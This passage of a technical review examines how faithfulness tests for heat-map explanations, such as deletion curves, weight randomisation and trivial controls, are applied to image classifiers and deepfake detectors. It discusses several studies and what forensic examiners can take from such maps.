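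Insertion rankings were more stable, especially on ResNet50. But Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images that the network represented very differently from its training images. They suspect that insertion mainly rewards maps that make the image look normal again quickly. For deletion, about 80% of the score came from images closer to the training data. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as Su and Luo did for BiCAM, didn't make the rankings stable either.

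A good replacement for the deleted pixels should remove the evidence without making the image strange, and none of the standard ones did both. Filling the gap with a generative model can put the evidence back. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test deletes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene. They instead synthesise an image that produces only zeros at the input of the network's last layer, and take the replacement pixels from it. This gave a better compromise between the two requirements, though each network needs its own image.

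Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran a similar comparison of gradient and attention methods in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. Their classifier uses a pretrained vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They deleted patches in four ways. Two replaced them with black or white patches whose values were far outside the range of the test scans, and a third used the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the deleted patches, so they drop out of the computation without being replaced. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

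| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

When patches are replaced with black, a random ranking does about as well as any method, presumably because black patches disrupt the classifier wherever they are. Attention masking separates the methods clearly. Poolpol and colleagues attribute near-random results to fixed-intensity replacement in general, but with white patches Grad-CAM still did much better than the random ranking.

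HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in every column. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't apply here because this classifier combines the scan's slices in a second transformer before it outputs a prediction.

The study's other pitfall is comparing methods that explain one class with methods that don't. Under attention masking, plain rollout scored 0.413, much worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps over the three classes, Grad-CAM's score worsened to 0.475 and that of rollout with gradients went from 0.336 to 0.409. They conclude that part of these two methods' advantage came from explaining a specific class. However, the averaged versions also used absolute gradients in place of the ReLU, so averaging may not be the only cause of the worse scores.

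The classifier was right for only 57% of the 116 test scans. This doesn't invalidate the tests, but the ranking might not hold for a more accurate classifier. Small differences in score also deserve little weight, because GMAR, another gradient method, scores 0.412 in one published table and 0.445 in another for what appears to be the same test.

### Comparing methods across different networks

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) propose that an explanation method is more faithful the closer it is to how the network reaches a decision. They trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers. They used attention rollout to explain ViT-Tiny, an ordinary vision transformer. They used Grad-CAM for Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid, and for two convolutional networks. They also used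 RISE, the classifier version of D-RISE, on all four networks as a common method. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for one training run of each network.

| Network and its method | Zeros | Random ranking, zeros | RISE, zeros | Network's own method, blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
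| ResNet18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Rollout and Grad-CAM ran on different networks, so the difference between their scores in the first column could come from the method or the network. The next two columns help show which. A random ranking scores about the same on all four networks, so ViT-Tiny isn't just more fragile when pixels are removed. RISE also scores about the same on all four, so ViT-Tiny isn't easier to explain either. This suggests that rollout's lead comes from the method and how well it fits the network.

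These results don't show that attention is a better source of explanations than gradients. The direct control was Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, which scored 0.492, about the same as random. But Jia and colleagues took the gradient at the last transformer layer, and the heat-map they print for it is blank. Only the class token's final vector reaches the classifier, so if they used that layer's output, the gradient at every image patch would be zero. The control would then have tested an empty map, and an earlier layer could have given a very different result. Resolution also confounds the comparison, because Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2 by 2 cells on these images, while rollout works on 256 patches.

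RISE's excellent scores also need some caution, because RISE finds important regions by setting random parts of the image to zero, and this deletion test removes regions the same way. Picard and colleagues prove that RISE is among the optimal methods for a linear model when removed values are replaced with zeros.

When blurring replaced zeros, ResNet18's Grad-CAM came first instead of rollout, which had led with zeros. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small, compact defect leaves enough of it for the network to recognise. They prefer zeros for wafers, where zero already means "no wafer here", but photographs of faces have no such blank value.

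### Randomising the weights

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers destroys what it has learned, so a heat-map that explains the network should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the layers one after another, from the output back to the input, and compared each new heat-map with the original. In a second version, they randomised only one layer. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the resulting heat-maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

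Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely changed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM's map by the guided-backpropagation map. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

Whether a method passes depends partly on how similarity is measured. For Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation of the absolute values also stayed high, while the correlation of the signed values dropped to about zero. Grad-CAM passed, but Adebayo and colleagues found that by structural similarity its maps scored among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed.

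A more basic limit of the test is that a map of pure random noise passes it perfectly, because a new draw of noise never resembles the old one. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights or on chance, not that it is faithful. Failing can also mislead, because randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower feature maps unchanged, and a method that multiplies by those maps will keep some of their structure.

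Later work is more cautious about the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) is the best-known critical reply, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites its authors when leaving out structural similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomisation only as a complementary check. The check still revealed a flaw in one method, whose maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the weights of the last three layers were randomised.

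The result of a weight-shuffling test can depend on which layers are shuffled. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), shuffling one layer at a time left correlations of up to 0.92 with the original map, while shuffling from the top down left at most 0.28. Randomising the whole network doesn't give a clear threshold for passing either. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.278 and an overlap of 0.042 between the maps of a trained and a fully random network. The same figures for two networks trained from different random starts would be a useful comparison.

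A randomisation test for explanations at attention maps must also randomise the module that computes the attention. Randomising only the classifier of a detector with attention pooling changes the gradients completely but leaves the attention maps the same, so any region that all the maps leave out is dark in the heat-maps from both before and after randomisation. Transformers raise the same issue. The test in *Playing the network backward* kept the trained weights that compute the queries, keys and values when it randomised the other layers of a vision transformer.

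### Trivial controls

A heat-map is put through the same test as a trivial control made without using the detector, and only its margin over the control counts in the method's favour. The right control depends on how an unfaithful heat-map could score well on the test. For deletion, it is a random ranking. For tests that multiply the image by its heat-map, like those Grinberg and colleagues used on speech, it is a uniform map. For overlap with an object or a forgery, it is a centred blob or a filled-in box.

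The wafer study shows why heat-maps need testing. ResNet18's Grad-CAM maps are smooth and look plausible when laid over the wafers, but viewed alone, they show nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner for all nine classes. Their deletion score of 0.486 is hard to interpret by itself, but random pixels score 0.498, so the maps' ranking of pixels was almost worthless.

The control should also damage the image in the same way as the heat-map. Jia and colleagues shuffled individual pixels, which scatters tiny holes over the wafer, while a Grad-CAM map removes large connected areas. Shuffling blocks of the same size would be a fairer comparison. The heat-map of a different image is an even stricter control. In aligned face crops, such a map has the usual size, smoothness and position over the eyes and mouth, but no information about the face being tested. If it does as well as the proper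 heat-map, the method mostly shows where faces have features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends another control, running the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights and treating the result as a null hypothesis. This control isn't strictly trivial, because it uses a network, but it catches results that come from the architecture or the image rather than from training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the randomisation tests to detectors that draw boxes.

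A faithfulness score measured on one set of images may not hold on another. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define faithfulness by how often inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. That frequency depends on which inputs occur, so they recommend measuring it again in each new setting. For a forgery detector, this means testing on compressed internet videos as well as clean benchmark clips.

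### Why deletion misfires on forgery detectors

A grey patch can look like a forgery to a forgery detector, because it has a sharp border, like a blending seam, and lacks the noise a camera leaves. Such a patch may also confuse an ordinary image classifier, but it is unlikely to resemble an object the classifier was trained to recognise, such as a zebra. Blurring avoids the hard border but removes fine detail, as a face generator may.

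Suppose a detector gives a forged face a "fake" logit of 3, of which the mouth contributes 2 and the cheek nothing, and that covering any region with a grey patch adds 2.5. Covering the mouth then raises the logit to 3.5, so a heat-map that correctly highlights the mouth appears to be wrong. Covering the cheek as a control raises the logit to 5.5, and comparing the two results reveals the mouth's contribution of 2. The difference is nearly lost if the results are given as probabilities, which are 0.97 for the mouth and 0.996 for the cheek.

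For a genuine face, the error is in the opposite direction. When the heat-map explains the "real" score, a patch placed anywhere lowers that score, so every map appears faithful, even random noise.

A control removes the problem only if its patches add as much false evidence as the patches the heat-map selects. If the detector responds to borders, that amount depends on the shape of the highlighted area. Four cells in a 2 by 2 block have a total border of 8 cell-edges, while four separate cells have 16. A scattered map would then add twice as much false evidence as a compact one, regardless of how accurate either map is.

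Inpainting is an especially poor remedy here because it fills the gap with generated content, which is what the detector is meant to detect. If the unaltered frame still exists, copying its pixels over the forged region would remove the forgery without generating anything new, though differences in colour or position could leave a new seam. Tsigos and colleagues avoid patches by adding adversarial noise to the highlighted regions.

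Attention masking seems more promising for transformers because it doesn't paint over the image, but the detector must work with missing patches. In a detector with attention pooling, one can instead set a region's attention values to zero. If a linear classifier follows the pooling, the elementwise heat-map always passes this test, because its values are calculated from the effect of that same change. The test could expose a bad heat-map of another kind, but it couldn't show whether the map's cells correspond to the right pixels.

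### Overlap with a manipulation mask

Checking whether the heat-map covers the pixels that the forger changed can't show what the detector's score depends on. This check does avoid the difficulties above, because it never runs the detector on an image altered for the test.

Jia and colleagues measured both overlap and deletion on photographs of manufactured objects with outlined defects. They compared RISE with each of four networks' own method, and in every case the map with the better overlap had the worse deletion score. On ResNet18, for example, RISE overlapped more with the defects than Grad-CAM did (0.165 against 0.133), but its deletion score was worse (0.886 against 0.413). The deletion test has its own faults, and they trained each network only once, but the results give little reason to use one measure as a substitute for the other.

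Overlap can penalise a faithful heat-map. If a forger replaces a square of 10 by 10 cells and the detector relies only on the seam around the inside edge, the faithful heat-map is a ring of 36 cells. Its overlap with the mask, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, is 0.36. A map that filled the whole square would score the maximum of 1, although 64 of its cells had no effect on the detector. Genuine faces have no mask, so overlap cannot test the explanations of false alarms.

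## What tests on forgery detectors have found

Silva and colleagues did not test their heat-maps, so any evidence on the 2022 method has to come from other detectors. Three studies of forged or generated images provide some. One of them tests a map that multiplies attention by its gradient at a pooling layer, which is the closest of their tests to the 2022 method.

### Adversarial noise in place of deletion

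Tsigos and colleagues credit Gowrisankar and Thing with finding that zeroing, blurring or randomising the important pixels can distort a face so much that a detector becomes better at calling it fake. To avoid adding this false evidence, both teams use adversarial noise, meaning slight pixel changes chosen to push the detector towards "real".

The software divides a forged face into regions of similar pixels and ranks them by their average value in the heat-map. It then attacks only the top one, two or three regions. In each round it tries 40 random noise patterns there, uses the detector's scores to estimate which changes make a "real" verdict more likely, and alters the pixels slightly in that direction. It stops when the detector labels the face "real" or after 50 rounds. The attack should succeed often in the regions that a good heat-map ranks highest, so lower detector accuracy after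 the attack suggests a better map.

The detector was an EfficientNetV2 network trained on FaceForensics++, a collection with four kinds of forgery. DeepFakes uses a neural network to replace the face, and FaceSwap uses computer graphics. Face2Face and NeuralTextures change the expression. The test set had 1,270 frames of each kind. The table gives the detector's accuracy after an attack on three regions.

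| Map used to choose the regions | DeepFakes | FaceSwap | Face2Face | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.977 | 0.924 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.571 | 0.728 | 0.737 | 0.432 |
| RISE | 0.686 | 0.734 | 0.622 | 0.513 |
| SHAP | 0.450 | 0.543 | 0.637 | 0.344 |
| SOBOL | 0.490 | 0.574 | 0.512 | 0.313 |
| LIME | 0.245 | 0.559 | 0.484 | 0.197 |

LIME hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. It did best on three of the four kinds of forgery. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did slightly better than LIME on FaceSwap. SOBOL, which measures how much each part of the image contributes to variation in the score, came second on Face2Face and NeuralTextures.

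However, LIME had an advantage because the attack works on whole regions and LIME scored those regions directly, whereas every other method produced a map that the software had to average over each region. Grad-CAM++ had a handicap because Tsigos and colleagues averaged its maps over all the convolutional layers instead of using the last one. Its result therefore provides little evidence about Grad-CAM++ as people normally use it, and none about gradients at attention maps.

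The comparison also lacks a simple control, such as adding noise to three randomly chosen regions. That might have lowered accuracy on NeuralTextures nearly as much as the least successful map, which brought it down from 0.924 to 0.513.

Like the random noise that Picard and colleagues studied, adversarial noise also gives results that depend on how sensitive the score is to a region, which can differ from how much the region contributed. A map made of gradients alone therefore suits this test better than one that multiplies each gradient by its corresponding value.

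Gowrisankar and Thing used the same kind of attack with a different heat-map, which explained why the detector called the genuine original "real". They then attacked the highlighted regions in the forged image. Tsigos and colleagues object that users want to know why an image was judged fake, and that many forgeries have no available original. They ran both versions of the attack on 150 images of each kind. On DeepFakes, LIME ranked best in their own version (0.101) and worst in Gowrisankar and Thing's (0.367).

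With Grad-CAM++, by contrast, maps of the genuine originals lowered accuracy further than maps of the forgeries on all four kinds of forgery, for example to 0.329 instead of 0.462 on DeepFakes. If both versions attacked the same number of regions, the original's map located the forgery's weak points better than the forgery's own map did. The two images show nearly the same face, so this is a milder control than using a map of an unrelated person, but Grad-CAM++ still did badly on it.

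### Seventeen maps against a random one

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, which studied photographs in marketplace reviews. Platforms approve refunds based on such photographs, and customers can now generate them with AI. The team collected 169,751 genuine photographs and 16,776 images from ten generators.

The detector uses the Perception Encoder, a pretrained vision transformer, with its weights unchanged. Attention pooling combines the encoder's 576 patch tokens into one vector. A small non-linear classifier receives this vector and 44 hand-designed statistics about the image's frequencies and fine noise.

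Kuturin and colleagues tested the maps on 60 fully generated images and on 200 photographs in which a generator had inserted an object or repainted an area. They blurred regions in the order each map ranked them and measured the average fall in the logit (AOPC). A map's advantage is its AOPC minus that of a random ranking of the same image. Bold in the table marks advantages whose 95% interval is entirely above zero. Overlap is the average precision of the map's ranking in picking out the edited pixels, so higher is better.

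| Map | Advantage, edited images | Advantage, generated images | Overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | – | – | 0.170 |
| Centred blob | +0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Edges in the image | +0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 |
| RISE | **+0.177** | **+0.106** | 0.459 (5 images) |
| Occlusion | **+0.176** | **+0.113** | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | **+0.159** | **+0.078** | 0.360 |
| SmoothGrad | **+0.128** | **+0.069** | 0.197 |
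| Integrated Gradients | **+0.119** | **+0.069** | 0.180 |
| Raw attention, last layer | **+0.065** | −0.032 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | +0.025 | +0.015 | 0.164 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.183 |
| Region ensemble | **+0.155** | **+0.059** | 0.466 |
| Object region | **+0.135** | +0.037 | 0.424 |
| Compact region | **+0.082** | +0.026 | 0.272 |
| Pool occlusion | **+0.064** | **+0.066** | 0.174 |
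| Patch anomaly | **+0.051** | +0.005 | 0.326 |
| Pool decomposition | **+0.045** | **+0.052** | 0.138 |

The last six maps are the team's own. Twelve of the seventeen maps beat the random ranking on edited images, and eight did on generated images. Chance would put about one of the 34 intervals above zero, so it doesn't explain the overall pattern. Neither trivial control beat the random ranking, and the centred blob did worse than random on generated images.

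The order at the top is less certain because occlusion blurs one patch at a time and records the fall in the logit, which is nearly what the test does. On an earlier version of the detector, replacing regions with the average colour instead of blurring them turned the region-based maps' advantage into a disadvantage, although all of those intervals included zero. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat this check on the final detector. Rollout does not use blurring, so its third place on both sets is more convincing.

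But rollout can beat the random ranking without any information about what the detector learned, because it ignores the classifier and the team never trained the encoder on forgeries. Rollout may do well because it finds the patches that contribute most to the pooled vector, and blurring those patches changes whatever a classifier computes from that vector.

RISE has the highest advantage on edited images, but only 5 of its 200 maps contain a positive value. The deletion test can still use the order of the negative values. However, if software set them to zero for display, the examiner would see a blank picture for the other 195 images.

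No Grad-CAM variant showed an advantage on either set. On generated images, Grad-CAM was worse than random, with an interval from −0.077 to −0.011. Averaging the gradient can't be the whole explanation, because LayerCAM weights each position separately and also failed to beat the control. LayerCAM came closest of the three.

The team also tried the relevance update of Chefer and colleagues in the audit, but its map was blank for every image because the gradients were missing. The encoder's code returns copies of the attention matrices that it computes alongside the main calculation. The logit doesn't depend on these copies, so they had no gradient in any of the 24 layers. The audit therefore isn't evidence for or against the method. The team's software also contains LeGrad, which averages the positive gradients of attention matrices, but they left it out of this run.

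On the overlap scores, too, a trivial control nearly matched the best map. The region ensemble scored 0.466 and the centred blob 0.462. The ensemble did better on the 58 images with small edits (0.336 against 0.290) but worse on the eight with the largest (0.743 against 0.925), because a very large edit nearly always covers the centre. The masks are also unreliable for the generator that inserts objects. They mark the area the generator was asked to change, but typically 34.5% of the area it changed lay outside the mask, compared with 1.14% and 0.19% for the two repainting tools.

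### Attention times gradient at the pooling layer

Pool decomposition is the only map in the audit that uses gradients taken at an attention map. Kuturin and colleagues describe it as the inner product of a token's contribution to the pooled vector and the gradient of the logit with respect to that vector. This is equivalent to attention times gradient, though they don't call it that. If $p$ is the pooled vector, $a_j$ the attention weight of token $j$ and $v_j$ its value vector, the token's score is $\langle \partial y/\partial p,\, a_j v_j\rangle$. As in any attention head, this equals $a_j\,\partial y/\partial a_j$. With several heads, the products are summed over the heads. The method therefore weights the attention map elementwise by its gradient and keeps negative values.

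Its advantage is 0.045 on edited images (interval 0.019 to 0.073) and 0.052 on generated images (interval 0.024 to 0.085). These intervals are slightly too narrow because the team treated the edited photographs as independent, although some share a background. In another of the team's runs, accounting for shared backgrounds widened the intervals by 4.8% to 63.7%. Even the largest widening would leave the lower limit for edited images just above zero.

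Evidence from a working forgery detector suggests that such a map is better than chance at finding regions the score depends on, but the effect is small. Among the maps that passed the control, pool decomposition had the smallest advantage on both sets. Its main practical merit is speed, as it takes 0.15 seconds per image while occlusion takes 45 seconds.

Using a gradient doesn't seem to be the main reason the map scores below the leading ones. Pool occlusion removes each token from the pooling in turn and recomputes the logit, so it measures the actual effect instead of a first-order estimate. It scored 0.064 and 0.066, only slightly higher than the gradient map, and the intervals overlap widely. Most of the gap to the leading maps must therefore arise before the pooling. After 24 layers of self-attention, each token carries information from the whole image, so blurring the pixels beneath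 a token doesn't necessarily remove what that token contributed.

This limits what the result implies for the 2022 method. Silva and colleagues used convolutional networks. A cell in such a network depends on a wide area, but it is usually tied more closely to its own position than a token in a transformer's last layer is. They also trained their attention maps on forged faces, whereas the Perception Encoder's attention had never been trained to detect forgeries. Both differences could favour the 2022 maps. The caption in their paper also suggests weighting each attention map by its average gradient, which the audit did not test at the pooling layer.

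The audit also doesn't show what the gradient adds to the attention, because Kuturin and colleagues didn't include the natural comparison, the pooling weights $a_j$ on their own. Their raw-attention map comes from the encoder's last layer. It did slightly better than pool decomposition on edited images and worse on generated ones.

Pool decomposition's overlap score of 0.138 was below the 0.170 of a random map, but this is weak evidence about whether the map is faithful. The detector recognised only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as fake. In the other 125, the edit did not lead to a "fake" verdict, so a faithful map could well give it a low or negative value. The result also depends on how one measures overlap. The map's brightest point fell inside the edited area in 24.0% of images, compared with 7.5% for the random map. The map still can't be used to show somebody where a photograph was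 edited, because its brightest point fell outside the edited area in the other 76%.

### The same map on a weaker detector

Kuturin and colleagues had earlier tested fifteen maps on a version of the detector that called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. No map beat the random ranking on those photographs. On the 60 generated images, two maps did: SmoothGrad and pool decomposition, which had an advantage of 0.24 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.51. The team attributes both results to chance, because about two such exceptions would be expected in 26 tests even if no map worked.

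They conclude that the ranking of explanation methods depends on the detector. The contrast between the two runs is weaker evidence for this than it seems. On edited images, rollout's advantage was higher on the earlier detector, at 0.24 (interval −0.04 to 0.56), than on the later one, at 0.159 (interval 0.126 to 0.197). The first run did not show that any map worked, but this does not show that the maps stopped working, because the run used half as many edited images and its results varied too much to detect advantages of the size found later.

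*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) provides stronger evidence of the detector's influence. Biswas tested the study's main detector, an Xception network trained on face swaps, on forgeries from 20 generators. It recognised some well and others hardly at all, with an area under the curve ranging from 0.95 for the face-swapping program SimSwap to 0.43 for SadTalker, which animates a face to match speech.

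For each image, Biswas divided the face into an 8 by 8 grid, removed one patch at a time and recorded the change in the probability of "fake". Biswas measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between these 64 changes and the patches' Grad-CAM values. Across the 20 generators, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with the detector's area under the curve.

An earlier analysis with ordinary deletion curves gave the opposite ranking. Biswas attributes this to probabilities near 1, which hardly change when the logit does. Ranks avoid this problem because every patch is removed from the same starting image and the probability always rises with the logit, so the order of the patches is the same on either scale unless rounding creates ties.

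The reason for the low correlation on unfamiliar generators is less clear. Biswas concludes that an incompetent detector's heat-map is unrelated to the evidence the detector uses. But Xception normally averages its last feature maps and applies one linear layer, and in such a network Grad-CAM, before its ReLU, divides the logit exactly among the cells, whether or not the verdict is right. The mismatch could come from the ReLU. The average probability of "fake" had a correlation of 0.998 with the area under the curve, so the detector classified many of the unfamiliar forgeries as real. In those images, much of the "fake" heat-map may have been zero, and patches that all score zero can't be ranked.

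Kuturin and colleagues' earlier detector had the same difficulty with edited photographs. In both studies, the worst results came from heat-maps for the class "fake" on images the detector had classified as "real". Repeating the tests on those images with heat-maps for "real" would show whether heat-maps fail on weak detectors or only when they explain the wrong class.

Biswas reports no trivial control, such as a centred blob. On a familiar kind of face swap, the detector may depend mostly on central patches, and such a blob would then also have a high rank correlation. Biswas acknowledges that the evidence is mostly correlational and that the study didn't check whether the maps change when the weights are randomised.

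If the pattern holds, heat-maps are least reliable for new kinds of forgery, where examiners need them most. Biswas found a partial warning sign that requires no labels. The detector tended to do worse when its probabilities were more uncertain over a batch of images from one generator. The correlation between uncertainty and performance was −0.84 for Xception but only −0.38 for a second convolutional network. The method also requires a batch of images from one generator, which an examiner with a single questioned video doesn't have.

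### A cause with no location

Kuturin and colleagues' detector missed so many edits because of how they had first tried to fix a more basic fault. In the original collection, the genuine photographs were WebP files, because the hosting service had converted them, and the generated ones were JPEGs. A detector trained on this collection scored 0.9999 for the area under the precision–recall curve (where 1 is perfect) on products it had never seen. When the team saved the generated test images as WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 on the same files, so the conversion doesn't ruin every detector, though these five were weak to begin with. Most of the trained detector's near-perfect score had come from recognising the file format.

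The team first tried to fix this by retraining the detector with the generated images converted to WebP. The new detector scored 0.9976 on converted test files. For generated images in their original format, however, its median probability of "fake" was 0.0004, and it caught only 24.7% of them. In a check of a few dozen files, it classified every file that had passed through the team's own converter as fake, including genuine photographs, because it had learned to recognise the converter.

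The second repair put both classes through the same final conversion. In a comparison of training runs with and without it, this step raised the score on original files by 0.176. The final detector scored 0.892 on those files, but its verdicts still depend on file history. When the team saved 3,000 images in eight different ways, the verdict changed at least once for 33.0% of all the images and 59.1% of the generated ones.

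A heat map can't reveal a fault like this, because compression affects the entire image rather than one region. A map for the first detector would still have had a brightest area, perhaps where fine texture preserved the most compression traces. Blurring that area would have removed some of them and lowered the score, so the map could have passed the deletion test. Kuturin and colleagues call this "a faithful map of the wrong cause". An examiner who saw a bright patch on a crack in a product would conclude that the crack looked artificial.

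This detector's 44 hand-designed statistics go straight to the classifier, so some of the evidence could also bypass the attention, and gradients at the attention weights would not show its contribution. But removing the statistics did not remove the fault. After the first repair, the detector scored 0.680 on original files with the statistics and 0.716 without them, while a version with neither the statistics nor the one-sided conversion scored 0.857. The features that pass through the attention had therefore also learned the file history.

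An examiner can check whether compression affects a detector's score by saving a single questioned image in several formats and running the detector on each copy. If the verdict changes when only the compression has changed, the score depends partly on how the image was stored. This test shows that dependence more directly than any heat-map.

Other researchers try to identify what the detector responds to as well as where. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas found 16 recurring patterns, each a direction in feature space, in an intermediate layer of an Xception forgery detector. They gave the patterns names such as "fake-mouth" and "real-nose". When they replaced the amounts of these patterns in one face's features with those from another face, the detector gave the modified features the same verdict as the second face in 87.34% of cases. They could correct 99.8% of the detector's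 errors by adding or removing selected patterns.

These interventions show that the patterns influence the verdict, which a heat-map alone can't establish. They are weaker evidence that the patterns are named correctly. Vanian and colleagues named each pattern partly by where it occurs on the face and partly by looking at the patches that activate it most. A pattern that responded to JPEG compression might occur mainly on smooth skin, and someone looking at the patches would probably name it after the skin.

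### What examiners can take from a heat-map

Van Lierop, Najdenkoska and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 400 studies in *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025*. They call explainability vital if forensic experts are to base conclusions in court on a detector. They want researchers to give it more attention, test detectors on forensically relevant material, and place them within a framework for evaluating evidence.

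A heat-map is hard to fit into such a framework. Forensic examiners often estimate how much more probable a finding is if the image is fake than if it is genuine. To do this for a bright patch on the mouth, they would need to know how often the same detector produces such a patch on forged faces and on genuine ones. None of the three studies measured these rates.

Van Lierop and colleagues also note that material in criminal cases often has low resolution and poor lighting. If faithfulness falls where the detector is weak, as Biswas's results suggest, heat-maps tested on clean benchmark images may be less reliable in casework.

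People's preferences are a poor way to choose between maps. Viewers can compare a heat-map with the image but not with the detector's calculation, so they tend to favour a map that marks the places where a forgery seems likely. Crowd workers in Draelos and Carin's study similarly favoured the less faithful map. Tsigos and colleagues support their ranking with examples in which LIME marks altered eyes, noses and mouths. The maps look right for those faces, but a detector relying on compression could also produce such maps by accident.

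Small display choices can make a map look more precise without changing the detector. Kuturin and colleagues prepared a version of their region ensemble for viewers by removing its weak background values. The share of the map inside the edited area rose from 0.278 to 0.476, so the edit seemed to stand out more clearly, but the overlap score fell from 0.486 to 0.434. The team offers this map to locate edits, not to explain the detector.

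Stability can also be misleading. JPEG compression of the images hardly changed rollout's maps, with a rank correlation of at least 0.994 between the maps before and after. In a related check, slight noise almost completely changed how gradient maps ranked the pixels. Rollout's stability would appeal to an expert who must produce the same picture twice for a court, but some of it comes from ignoring the classifier.

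Kuturin and colleagues ran no study with moderators, so they can't say whether any of their maps improves a person's decisions. A study could test this by giving some moderators the correct heat-maps and others the heat-maps of different images, without telling them which they had. If both groups caught the detector's errors equally often, the correct maps would not have helped, even if the moderators liked them.
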